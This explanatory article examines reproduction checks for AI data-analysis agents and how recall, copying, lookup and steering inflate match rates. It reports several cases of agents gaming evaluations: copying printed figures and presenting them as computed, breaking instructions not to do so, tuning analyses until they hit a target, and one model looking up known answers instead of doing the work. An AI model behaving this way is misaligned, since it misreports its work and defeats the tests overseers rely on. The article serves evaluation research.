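# Reproducing published results as a test of AI data analysis when the model may remember the answer

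## What a reproduction check tests and how a remembered answer defeats it

A reproduction check tests an AI system that analyses scientific data. The tester gives the system the data from a published study, asks for the result, and compares the answer with the published number. The tester takes a match as a sign that the system can do that kind of analysis. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, describe this as a common way to evaluate AI research systems, and cite benchmarks that rely on it in machine-learning engineering, astrophysics and scientific discovery more broadly.

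AI analysts of this kind run on language models, which are trained on a large body of text that includes scientific articles, textbooks and public datasets. The published number may have been in that text. A model that learned it there can give the right answer after a wrong analysis, or after no analysis.

### Known-answer tests

The reproduction check is a kind of known-answer test, in which the tester runs a procedure on an input whose correct output is already known, to see whether the procedure works. Encryption software is tested this way. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) uses a secret key to turn a block of 16 bytes into another block of 16 bytes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes test vectors for it, each consisting of a key, a message and the encrypted block that a correct program must return. The test files of BoringSSL, an encryption library,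 contain one of them. Its key is the bytes 00, 01, 02 and so on up to 0F, its message is 00, 11, 22 and so on up to FF, and the correct output begins 69C4E0D8. A programmer who has written a new version of AES runs it on that key and message. If even one bit of the output differs, the program has a mistake. Under the security requirements on Mozilla's *VE 09* page, encryption modules must run such a test on every approved algorithm each time they power up, and any difference from the known answer counts as a failure.

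Passing a check proves less than failing it. Microsoft's *AES test vectors* points out that the standard has only one or two examples for each key length, so a small error could get past them. AES replaces bytes using a table of 256 entries. A single encryption with the shortest key makes 200 lookups in that table, so at least 56 entries go unused, and a typo in one of those would not change the output.

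A program could also pass without encrypting anything if it contained one line that returns the published output whenever it receives the published key and message. NIST's *CAVP Testing* page allows programmers to use its published vectors only for informal checks and warns that they do not replace formal validation. Software for formal validation, which the US government's data catalogue lists as *Automated Cryptographic Validation Test System Generators and Validators* (2022), generates vectors for the particular implementation under test and then checks the responses. A stored list of old answers is no use against new vectors. In practice, a programmer has to put such a list into an AES routine on purpose, whereas a language model can absorb answers merely because people have posted them on the web.

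Published studies are a convenient way to test AI analysts. The data are often free to download, and the abstract gives an answer that experts have already worked out, so nobody has to pay a statistician to produce one. But because the studies are public, they also end up in the text that models are trained on.

### Reproduction and replication

The example from here on is a hypothetical trial in which some patients received a drug for chronic pain and others a placebo. The published effect is 0.18, meaning that patients on the drug improved by 0.18 standard deviations more than those on the placebo. The data file has one row per patient, and its column for blood pressure at enrolment contains a 0 wherever nobody took a reading. The published analysis treated those zeros as missing and adjusted for blood pressure. Someone who treats the zeros as real readings gets 0.12.

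Recovering 0.18 from that file is a reproduction, while enrolling new patients and running the trial again would be a replication. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) similarly defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data. The Academies' committee also warns that scientific fields use the two words in different and sometimes contradictory ways. The data and code that researchers post so that others can reproduce their work are usually called a replication package, which adds to the confusion.

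A reproduction can succeed even when the finding is false. If the trial's staff recorded the pain scores carelessly, a perfect reproduction still gives the same unreliable 0.18. The check therefore tests the analyst's work and gives no evidence about the drug.

What a reproduction check tests also depends on what the analyst receives. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), the systems received the original code as well as the data, so they had to get someone else's program to run and find the right figure in its output. That takes skill, since old research code often breaks on a new machine, but it doesn't require analytic decisions such as how to treat zeros. Giving the system only the data and a description of the question, which testers also call "reproduction", comes closer to testing data analysis.

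### How a published number gets into a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers collect web pages, books, articles and computer code, cut the text into short pieces called tokens, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that came next slightly more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens gives the model grammar, general knowledge and some ability to reason. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and finish tasks.

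This training procedure does not separate general rules from particular facts. If the sentence reporting the drug's effect appears in the article's abstract, a press release and forty later articles that cite the trial, a model makes fewer errors by predicting "0.18" at that point, just as it does by predicting a verb in the right tense. Repetition matters most. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier research showing that models memorize text they see repeatedly, and adds that this applies to datasets too. A table usually circulates as a CSV file, which is plain text with commas between the values.

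Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, note that textbooks, tutorials and code repositories have reprinted classic tables, labels included, for decades. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) extends this concern to UCI, Kaggle and OpenML, the public collections from which researchers draw most of their practice data. It criticises five studies that used such datasets without checking whether the models had already seen them.

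Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-4 could write out the whole of two well-known small tables, one of flower measurements (Iris) and one of wines. This is hard to explain except by memory, because general knowledge about flowers does not determine the petal width of one particular flower. Models newer than those of 2024 also remember some tables. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 labelled rows from a table with one class left out, then asked it to label the rows of the missing class. Ordinary classifiers scored zero because they had never seen that label. Claude recovered the original labels almost perfectly for Iris and for a breast cancer table.

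Models' memory of datasets is patchy, though. The tests in *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) drew almost no correct rows of Adult (census records) or Titanic (passenger records) from any model, although both are among the best-known datasets. An earlier paper by Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024), also titled *Elephants Never Forget*, describes tables whose important statistics a model can reproduce even though it can't reproduce the rows. This matters for a reproduction check because the check asks for a single statistic. A tester who asks the model for row 212 of the trial file and gets nonsense can't conclude that the trial is new to the model, because the model may still remember the 0.18.

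Contamination is the presence of a test's answers or data in a model's training text. It makes recall possible, which means giving an answer learned in training instead of computing it from the data supplied. The training cutoff is the date after which nothing, or almost nothing, entered the training text. For the two systems they tested, Alizadeh and colleagues give cutoffs of April 2025 for Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and May 2024 for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex. A study that appeared after the cutoff is a safer test, but the journal's publication date can mislead because a preprint or the data may have been online a year earlier.

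An agent is a language model with software that lets it write and run code, read files and act over many steps. These tools make a large difference in data analysis. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested a language model without them, asking it to label rows of a table in one pass with no code. Its accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, while the accuracy of standard statistical methods held steady or improved. An agent can instead write the regression in R or Python, run it, read the error message and try again. In experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code fixed missing packages and broken file paths without human help. The same tools also give an agent more ways to find the answer without computing it.

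### Routes to a matching number

Suppose a tester gives an agent the file from the pain trial, and the agent returns 0.18 or a number within the tolerance. The tolerance is how far a reproduced number may be from the published one and still count as a match. Say it is 0.02 in either direction. The agent could have reached its answer in any of eight ways.

1. Correct computation. The agent notices that nobody has a blood pressure of 0, treats those entries as missing, fits the appropriate model and gets 0.18.
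2. Recall. The column names match a trial in the training text, and the agent reports 0.18 from memory, perhaps after running some code whose output it disregards.
3. Copying from a supplied paper. The tester included the article so that the agent could read the methods, and the abstract gives the effect as 0.18.
4. Lookup on the web. The agent has a search tool and finds the article, or a blog post about it.
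5. Steering, which means trying analysis choices until the result agrees with a number known in advance. The first run gives 0.12, so the agent drops a clinic, changes the adjustment variables, and stops when 0.18 appears.
6. Special-casing, which means treating a recognised dataset by remembered rules or values that the agent would not apply to an unfamiliar one. The agent removes the eleven patients whom the authors removed, although nothing in the file or its documentation gives a reason to.
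7. An informed guess. Painkillers of this type tend to show small benefits, so the agent offers 0.2 without having computed anything.
8. Luck. The agent takes the zeros at face value and also mislabels a group of patients, the two mistakes happen to offset each other, and the result is 0.17.

Only correct computation shows the ability the tester wants to measure. The other ways of matching a published figure weaken the evidence by different amounts, and they can combine. The agent can get the figure from memory, a supplied paper or the web, then report it directly or steer its analysis towards it. Guessing and luck need no access to the figure, so hiding it doesn't rule them out.

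Real experiments show signs of most of these routes. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to work out, by experiment, what the parts of a small language model do when it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Human researchers had published the answer years earlier. The team then used a recall probe, which asks for the published answer without providing the data or the means to compute it. Claude listed the components and their functions, including their positions in the network. During the analysis, it had never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations did not use the published paper's vocabulary, and its score was well short of perfect. A model may therefore be recalling an answer even if it doesn't say so and its results don't fully match the published ones. A further test, in which the team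 scrambled the experimental results, suggested that the agent did use its evidence to a substantial degree. On another task, the same model could guess an explanation close to the published one without experiments, which Haklay and colleagues attribute in part to the small number of plausible answers.

*ReproBAIT* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents must rebuild three published AI tools for biology. On the most complex tool, scores dropped sharply for every agent except GPT-5.6 Sol, which had looked up known structures instead of reproducing the tool.

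The clearest evidence of copying comes from ten tasks that Alizadeh and colleagues designed so that the correct answer was "this cannot be reproduced", because data or code were missing. Both agents identified all ten when they did not have the paper. When its PDF was in the folder, they did so less often and tended to report the printed figure as though they had computed it. The obvious countermeasure is masking, which means deleting the results from a paper before the agent sees it.

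The evidence for steering is limited. Alizadeh and colleagues describe a case much like the pain trial, in which the code yields 0.12, the paper prints 0.18, and an agent adjusts the sample and covariates until its result matches. They then wrote a prompt that encouraged this, asking agents to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the paper's. Overall accuracy held steady or rose. But in nearly all the benchmark's tasks, the supplied code already produces the right figure, so an agent that ran the code faithfully would score the same as one that searched for the figure. The prompt did harm on the ten impossible tasks, where both agents took the missing values from the PDF. Both agents copied under pressure, but the study leaves open how often agents steer when code and paper disagree.

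### Dataset knowledge and inserted answers

Special-casing is the hardest route to judge because a good analyst should have some knowledge of a familiar dataset. For example, the Pima diabetes data, which Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorized, records glucose, blood pressure, body mass index and similar measurements for a group of women. According to documentation on the R Project site, the repository's index lists the table as having no missing values, but some entries are physically impossible, such as a blood pressure or body mass index of 0. A corrected version exists for this reason.

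An agent that opens this file and marks the impossible zeros as missing has done well. It may have noticed that the values made no sense, or it may have remembered the flaw from tutorials that use this table. The difference hardly matters for the quality of the analysis, because anyone can check that a living patient cannot have a blood pressure of 0, and this holds for every file that records the blood pressure of living patients. A competent analyst would not apply the same rule to the table's column for number of pregnancies, where 0 is an ordinary value.

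When an agent writes a remembered coefficient into its code, it has no reason for the number that would apply to another dataset. A practical test is to ask whether the agent would do the same thing with an unfamiliar table that had the same features. Marking a body mass index of 0 as missing passes because that value is impossible in any table, but inserting a remembered coefficient of 0.18 fails.

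Some choices fall between these and are harder to classify. Leaving out the eleven patients in the pain trial is sound practice if the file shows that they never took the drug, but it is special-casing if the agent's only reason is that the published sample was smaller by eleven. The code would be identical in both cases. It would run on the real data and produce a real estimate, and a reader of the script would see a normal exclusion rule. A copy of the dataset altered so that its correct answer differs from the published one can distinguish the two cases, because a remembered rule then gives the wrong answer.

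Anonymization tries to prevent recognition by removing titles, authors, identifiers or variable names that would reveal which study or dataset is in use. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) renamed the variables, slightly changed the numbers and removed identifying columns in datasets from published sources before giving them to models. Light changes like these remove the cue for recall but keep the meaning of the columns. If the tester goes further and renames blood pressure "X3", the agent also can't use its expertise, because it can't tell what a 0 in that column means.

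### What the check is meant to license

A hospital runs a reproduction check on the pain trial to learn whether it can give the agent next year's trial, which has no published article to remember, copy or look up. If the agent computed the published 0.18, it should be able to do the same kind of work on the new trial, to the extent that the two trials are similar. If it remembered the number, the hospital has learned nothing about how the agent handles zeros, and will probably find out from a wrong estimate that looks as tidy as a correct one.

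Steering can still happen with new data, even though there is no published figure to aim at. The people who ran the trial usually have hopes for it, and if they mention them in the instructions, they supply a target. Alizadeh and colleagues make this point about ordinary requests that do not look like invitations to cheat, such as asking an agent to make sure its results align with the published findings.

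A journal may instead want an agent to audit a submitted article by running its code and checking whether it produces the claimed number. Here the agent works on the study being audited and has the answer in front of it. Copying does the most harm in this case, because an agent that takes its figure from the manuscript will confirm every manuscript, including those whose code produces a different number.

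## How much a matching number proves

Suppose the agent returns 0.18 on the pain trial, matching the published figure. How much this should raise the hospital's confidence depends on how much more likely an agent with a correct analysis is to match the figure than an agent with a wrong one. If both are about equally likely to match it, even an exact match is almost no evidence that the analysis is correct.

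### The likelihood ratio

Let s be the chance that a correct analysis matches the published number. s is below 1 because competent analysts can differ over details such as how to handle patients who dropped out. Let g be the chance that a wrong analysis matches by luck, and r the chance that an agent whose analysis is wrong reports the published number from memory.

An agent with a wrong analysis can match in two ways. With probability r it reports the number from memory. Otherwise it reports what it computed, and that matches with probability g. Its total chance of matching is r + (1 − r)g, so a match favours a correct analysis over a wrong one by the ratio

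s / (r + (1 − r)g)

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds that the analysis is correct by this ratio.

Suppose s = 0.95, g = 0.05, and the hospital thought before the check that the agent had a 30% chance of analysing such a trial correctly, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. If the model has no memory of the trial, r is 0 and the ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. A match then raises the odds to 8.1, or a probability of 89%. If agents with wrong analyses report the remembered number half the time, the denominator grows to 0.525, the ratio drops to 1.8, and the same match raises the probability from 30% to only 44%.

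| r | Chance that a wrong analysis matches | Ratio for a match | 30% becomes, after a match | Ratio for a mismatch | 30% becomes, after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 19 | 89% | 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 6.6 | 74% | 0.06 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 1.8 | 44% | 0.11 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 1.05 | 31% | 0.53 | 18% |

Much of the drop in the ratio happens at low values of r. An r of 0.05 roughly halves it, from 19 to 9.7, so a tester can't ignore recall even if they think it is unlikely.

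Recall also makes a mismatch weaker evidence. The likelihood ratio for a correct analysis after a mismatch is (1 − s) / ((1 − r)(1 − g)), which is normally far below 1, so a mismatch is strong evidence of a mistake. As r grows, more agents with wrong analyses report the remembered number, and fewer of them produce a mismatch. A larger share of the remaining mismatches then comes from agents that did sound work, got a slightly different answer and reported it. At r = 0.9 the ratio is 0.53, and a mismatch lowers the probability that the analysis is correct only from 30% to 18%.

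### Assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes that an agent with a correct analysis always reports its own result. But an agent that gets a defensible 0.24 and remembers 0.18 might also report 0.18. If it does so as often as an agent with a wrong analysis does, the ratio for a match hardly changes (1.9 instead of 1.8 at r = 0.5), but the ratio for a mismatch stays at 0.05 whatever r is. Mismatches become rarer as r rises, but each one is equally strong evidence of a wrong analysis. This assumption may be more realistic, because an agent whose result disagrees with its memory can't easily tell whether its analysis is wrong.

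The formula also assumes that the published number is right. If the trial's published analysis had treated the zeros in the blood pressure column as real measurements and reported 0.12, a careful agent would fail the check and one that made the same mistake would pass.

Another assumption is that memory affects only the reported number, not the quality of the analysis. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had language models reanalyse 180 published studies, and they point out that a model might write better code for a study it has seen, even if it can't recall the result. An agent helped in this way has analysed the old trial correctly but may do worse on next year's trial, and no ratio computed on the old trial can reveal that.

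A tester also doesn't know r and g in advance, but can estimate the denominator by measuring how often the model matches the published number without doing any computation.

Checking several numbers from the same paper makes a lucky match less likely, but it may not rule out recall, because the article prints the numbers together and a model that memorized one may have memorized the rest. Suppose the agent must match the drug's effect, its standard error and the average pain score in the placebo group. If lucky matches were independent, a wrong analysis would get all three right about once in 8,000 tries, and without recall the ratio would be in the thousands. But if the model memorized the numbers together, then at r = 0.5 half of all agents with wrong analyses still match all three, and the ratio can't exceed 2 however many numbers the tester adds. In general it can't exceed 1/r, because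 extra numbers push g towards zero but leave r unchanged. Extra numbers help more when the model is unlikely to have learned them together. For example, the drug's effect may appear in an abstract and forty citing articles, while the average age of the placebo patients at one clinic may appear nowhere in print.

### Tolerance and lucky matches

The tolerance largely determines g. Testers who compare many studies need a common unit. Social scientists often use Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores within the groups. The 0.18 in the pain trial is a Cohen's d.

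Suppose wrong analyses of the trial give results spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.8. A tolerance of ±0.05 accepts results from 0.13 to 0.23, a tenth of that range, so g is 0.10. A tolerance of ±0.20 accepts results from −0.02 to 0.38, so g is 0.40. With s at 0.95 and no recall, the ratio is 9.5 under the narrow tolerance and 2.4 under the wide one, so a match raises the hospital's 30% to 80% under the narrow tolerance but only to 50% under the wide one. The wide tolerance also accepts the 0.12 that comes from taking the zeros at face value, which the narrow one rejects. It even accepts 0, so an agent that scrambled the treatment labels and found no effect would probably pass.

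Mislabelled patients and badly measured variables tend to pull an estimate towards zero, which makes small published effects easier to match by accident. Results from Holtdirk and colleagues fit this. At a tolerance of ±0.05, Claude Opus 4.7 matched 29% of studies with a published effect below 0.2 and 33% of those between 0.2 and 0.5, but only 15% of those between 0.5 and 0.8 and 16% of those with larger effects. They ran this comparison because large published effects may come from selective reporting, which could be part of the explanation. The fixed tolerance could also produce this pattern alone, since 0.05 is a quarter of an effect of 0.2 but a sixteenth of an effect of 0.8. Their scoring also counted an estimate as negative only if the agent concluded that the effect ran opposite to the claim, so a small estimate on the wrong side of zero counted as a small positive one if the verdict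 was "inconclusive".

Expressing results as Cohen's d adds another way for a wrong analysis to match the published result. Holtdirk and colleagues convert each test statistic into a correlation and then into d. For a t-test, the usual formulas reduce to 2t divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of patients), so a t of 1.8 with 400 degrees of freedom gives 0.18. The formula doesn't depend on which outcome the agent tested or whether it adjusted for blood pressure, so an agent that analysed the wrong column could get 0.18 without making an arithmetic error.

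Widening the tolerance from ±0.05 to ±0.20 raised the match rates in their experiment from 24% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 34% to 58% for GPT-5.5 and from 31% to 55% for GLM-5.1. Some of the extra matches are presumably reasonable alternative analyses and others mistakes, but the match rates don't show which are which. On the 82 studies that human researchers had also reanalysed, Claude matched 40% and the humans 28% under the narrow tolerance. Under the wide tolerance, the rates were nearly equal, at 65% for Claude and 66% for the humans.

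A value of 0.95 for s looks far too high for a task in which the analyst receives the data and a one-sentence claim. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, a 2026 project on 100 published studies, at least five researchers independently reanalysed the data behind one claim from each study. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within ±0.05 of the original effect. Some of the others may have been wrong, so 0.34 probably understates s.

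If s were 0.34 and g were 0.05, a match would favour a correct analysis by a factor of 6.8 without recall and 0.65 at r = 0.5. A ratio below 1 means that the match counts against the agent, and it would lower the hospital's 30% to 22%. This happens because careful analysts working from a vague question often disagree with the paper, while an agent repeating the paper's number always matches it. Specifying the method doesn't always solve this, though it should leave correct analyses less room to differ. Claude Opus 4.7 matched 24% of the studies when Holtdirk and colleagues gave it the full article, 24% without the methods section and 22% with only the abstract.

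### Steering towards a known number

The value of g applies to an agent that makes one attempt, but an agent that knows the target can keep trying variants of the analysis until one matches. If each attempt has a 5% chance of landing within the tolerance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one match is 40% after ten attempts and 64% after twenty. Real variants of an analysis resemble one another, so these figures are only rough, but they show how quickly repeated attempts weaken the protection that a low g gives the tester.

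Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report this range of results in astronomy in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*. Their agents tried to reproduce a 2022 article by Rix and colleagues about old stars, poor in heavy elements, that are concentrated towards the centre of the Milky Way. Rix and colleagues gave the spread of these stars as about 2.7 kiloparsecs (one kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). Every run confirmed the concentration, but the runs repeatedly failed to match the published figures. Even the article's selection rules produced a different sample, with nearly 30,000 stars instead of the 18,000 to 20,000 used in the published analysis.

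The team then listed the choices that the article left open. An analyst could use any of three plausible definitions of the sample, include or leave out the sky near the plane of the galaxy, and correct or not correct a known bias in the Gaia satellite's measurements. The team fixed the twelve possible combinations before running any of them. All twelve ran without errors and gave estimates from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, including one of about 2.70.

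An agent that picked one of these combinations at random would match the target one time in twelve, but an agent that knew the target and ran all of them would match every time. It could then submit a script containing only the combination that worked.

In this case, matching the target would have led to a sensible choice. The matching combination included the correction for Gaia's bias, which Rix and colleagues had given as +0.02 thousandths of an arcsecond. Gaia measures distance by parallax, the apparent shift of a star as the Earth circles the Sun. A star 8 kiloparsecs away, roughly as far as the centre of the galaxy, shifts by only 0.125 thousandths of an arcsecond, so the correction brings it more than a kiloparsec closer. The agents had read the value but did not realise it belonged in this calculation until they saw its effect in the twelve results. Still, a match can't prove that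 a choice was right, because with more options on the list, a poor sample and an unsuitable sky region could also combine to give 2.7.

The evidence here is one quantity from one article, and the preprint still has placeholders for the names of the models and the number of runs. Wang and colleagues state that the published value played no part in generating the twelve combinations. But they had already used earlier runs to trace why their results didn't match that value, so it may have influenced which choices they thought to vary. Their wider audit suggests that published methods often leave choices open. In 11 of 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, they found at least one ambiguity in the method that allowed more than one analysis path.

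Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether agents select among defensible analyses. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same data and question but different personas, each a short paragraph stating a belief. When the question was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, for example, one persona was pro-immigration and another anti-immigration. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, with access to the earlier results, and then chose one of the hundred to report.

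The reports followed the personas on all four topics in the experiment: immigration, coffee and health, social media and teenage mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. On immigration, the gap between the two camps was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to remove any real link, a smaller gap remained, which must have come from the agents' choices.

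The agents' logs show how the gap arose. In the first round, the two camps got nearly identical results. The gap widened as the agents chose what to try next, and again when they picked the final model. Two agents saw almost the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and began adjusting for them. Either response would look reasonable in a published paper.

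Methodological review caught little of this. An AI reviewer running on a different company's model found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training rated 40 of the reports, and a majority passed 31, although the reviewers agreed only modestly with one another. All the reviewers, human and AI, worked from a summary of the chosen analysis, so they could judge whether it was defensible but not how many others the agent had discarded.

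These agents were given a direction to favour but no target number, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent steers towards a remembered value such as 0.18. Being able to try several analyses also seems to matter. Holtdirk and colleagues told their agents to commit to a single analysis, and prompts that encouraged a favourable or a sceptical reading of the claim barely changed the match rate.

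Logs like these could also be used to measure how easy a published number is to reach. Miao and colleagues pooled the immigration models from both personas and a neutral one, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. About 71% gave a negative estimate and the rest a positive one. The collection cost about $100. A tester could build a similar one for the pain trial, using agents that don't know the 0.18, and count how many reasonable analyses fall within the tolerance. If one in twelve does, an agent that tries a dozen has a good chance of finding a match.

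### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists have faced the same problem. In 1932 Frank Dunnington published a measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio and warned that "It is easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value". His calculation depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. According to Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, he asked his machinist to make this angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. Dunnington measured the true angle only after he had finished the rest of the analysis, so he could not work out his answer before then.

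Klein and Roodman's best-known example of the danger is the speed of light. Four measurements from the 1930s cluster about 17 kilometres per second away from the later, much more precise value. An earlier review of those experiments suggested that researchers may have kept looking for errors until their result came close to the accepted figure, and then stopped. This could happen without any dishonesty. An agent that gets 0.12, searches for bugs and finds a real one has done good work. But if it would not have searched after getting the published 0.17 from two offsetting mistakes, it is steering towards the published value, even if every analysis it tries is reasonable.

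Small choices in an analysis can add up to a false result. Particle physicists select events with a series of rules called cuts, and Klein and Roodman work through a search with 2,500 events and ten cuts that each keep 90% of them. If knowing the result leads the physicists to set each cut so that it keeps 1% too many events in the region of interest, they get a signal of three standard deviations where none exists. Klein and Roodman add that such a consistent bias is hard to produce in practice.

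They also call the historical evidence circumstantial. For four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron, they found that new measurements tended to be closer to the previously published average than to the modern value. But they chose the examples themselves, and laboratories that share a technique also share its errors.

Physicists adopted blind analysis more widely from about 1990. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes how the KTeV experiment, which measured a small asymmetry between matter and antimatter, hid its answer from its own team. The fitting program added a secret random constant to every result and sometimes flipped the sign as well. The team could compare methods and check for stability, but it could not tell whether a change moved the answer towards the expected value. It uncovered the real result one week before announcing it. *Reproducibility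 and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) adds that blinding works only if the collaboration agrees to accept whatever emerges, without changing any step afterwards.

Roodman argues that agreement with earlier measurements contains no real information about whether an analysis is internally correct. This is a sensible rule for physicists who can see the expected value while they work, but it is too strong as a general statement. When the target is right and the analyst can neither see nor remember it, a match has a ratio of 19 in the example above.

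The KTeV physicists knew roughly what answer to expect, but the constant hid their own result, so their expectations couldn't bias it. A tester can't easily remove 0.18 from a language model's weights but could similarly have the analysis software disguise the agent's estimate. However, an agent that can write and run its own code could refit the regression outside that software and see the undisguised estimate. Klein and Roodman limit their claims to unintentional bias, and the method relies on analysts who don't go looking for the hidden number.

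## Hiding the published result from the agent

An agent can copy 0.18 out of the pain trial's article only if it has the article. Copying is therefore easier to study by experiment than the other ways an agent can get the right number without doing the analysis. A tester runs the same tasks with and without the published result in view, and the gap between the two scores roughly shows how much the agent copied. Testers make the same comparison with and without the titles and author names that anonymization removes. Neither gap measures only cheating, because a paper also explains how its authors did the analysis, and an agent without that explanation may do worse even if it would not have copied the result.

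### Three collections of published studies

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 111 tasks drawn from 20 peer-reviewed astrophysics papers. Most tasks were written by an author of the paper they came from. One of the easiest asks how many stars in a table from the Gaia satellite meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). One of the hardest asks the agent to write a program, following the paper's description, that computes the gravitational forces in a simulated universe, and to report the program's error. The agent receives the manuscript and the data but not the authors' code, and has up to six hours. It gets credit for a task only if every number it submits falls within a preset tolerance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average score, 22%, and the other six models scored between 14% and 19%. All seven models date from 2025, so these scores are a poor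 guide to current agents, and the experiments on hiding results are more useful.

The agents in SocSci-Repro-Bench, the benchmark by Alizadeh and colleagues, have a much easier job because they receive the original code. The benchmark has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. About 40% require a number, and almost as many require interpreting a plot, such as naming the measure with the highest coefficient. Another 29 are yes-or-no questions, which an agent can guess correctly half the time. The team ran each paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. A correct analysis should almost always match, so s in the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

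Claude Code answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and Codex 62.1%, averaged over three runs. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers and Codex for 35.8%. Codex gave no usable result on 17.8% of tasks, usually because it could not repair a broken file path or a missing software package, whereas Claude Code always produced a result. Codex had scored 47.2% with the same instructions as Claude Code, so the team gave it extra advice on fixing such problems before the runs reported here.

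Holtdirk and colleagues reanalysed 180 studies published between 2009 and 2018. The studies came from a project called SCORE, which had already extracted their main claims. The agent receives the data, the full article and a one-sentence claim in plain language, and has to write its own code. The researchers preregistered their methods on June 10, 2026, before running the analysis. They ran the agent five times independently on each study and compared the average estimate with the published effect. The 24% match rate given earlier for Claude Opus 4.7 at ±0.05 is based on these averages. The agent reached the paper's qualitative conclusion in 80% of studies. These rates exclude 11 studies in which no run gave a valid estimate. Counting those as misses lowers the 24% to 22%.

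For some of the 180, the original data were unavailable, so the agent analysed data from a later replication. These are not reproductions in the sense used here, and a correct analysis of new data will usually give a somewhat different number.

### Masking

Deleting every "0.18" from a paper is not enough to mask the result. If the pain trial's abstract gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.31, an agent could still get 0.18 by taking the midpoint.

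Ye and colleagues cut each manuscript into pieces about a paragraph long and had a language model copy out each piece word for word, replacing any number that gave away an answer with a marker. They gave the model the task descriptions and the correct answers so that it could identify these numbers. They then had a language model search the masked text for values missed in the first pass. They also removed the figures. The masking cost less than $5 per paper.

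They also ran the agents once on the unmasked manuscripts, with everything else the same. They instructed the agents not to use values quoted in the paper and to return nothing for any result the agents could not compute.

| Model | Score with masking | Score without masking | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19% | 46% | +27 |
| o4-mini | 14% | 23% | +9 |
| o3 | 16% | 24% | +8 |
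| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 22% | +7 |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 16% | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 16% | −3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 19% | −3 |

Ye and colleagues' figures show that only one model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, gained 15 to 20 points or more by copying, although they write that "certain agents" did. Three others gained 7 to 9 points. The remaining three lost a little, which is probably noise, since the masked scores have an uncertainty of two or three points and the unmasked ones come from a single run.

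Even so, masking can change which model looks better. Claude Sonnet 3.7 looks more than twice as capable as Claude Sonnet 4.5 without masking, but slightly worse with it. A laboratory choosing an analyst from the unmasked scores would have picked the model most likely to break its instructions.

The copying often came after several failed attempts at a task. This is the worst case for the tester, because the agents that copy are mostly those whose own analysis is wrong. Like recall, copying makes a match weaker evidence that the agent can do the analysis.

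Newer models may still copy published results. The three models in the table that gained nothing were the most recent from their developers, but they were tested with only one set of instructions, which included a strict and repeated ban, and a later Claude model did copy in an experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, described below. At $5 per paper, masking is cheaper than testing how each new model behaves.

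Another weakness of masking is that it replaces only the target numbers, so the agent can still identify the paper from the remaining text. If the model remembers the paper's results, that text is a strong cue for recalling them.

### Anonymization

Alizadeh and colleagues tested the effect of anonymizing papers using CORE-Bench, an older benchmark whose papers come from CodeOcean, a site where researchers deposit their code together with the software environment it needs. They used the 28 social science papers, which have 54 tasks. The original benchmark lets the agent see paper titles, author names and DOIs (permanent identifiers for articles). Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% on this version. When the team removed the identifying details, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%.

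Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the original scores mixed retrieval of known answers with real reproduction. If so, Claude Code had been retrieving the answers to about one task in nine, and Codex to nearly one in four. However, the share of tasks on which Codex failed to produce a result also rose, from 0% to 16.7%, and those failures need a separate explanation.

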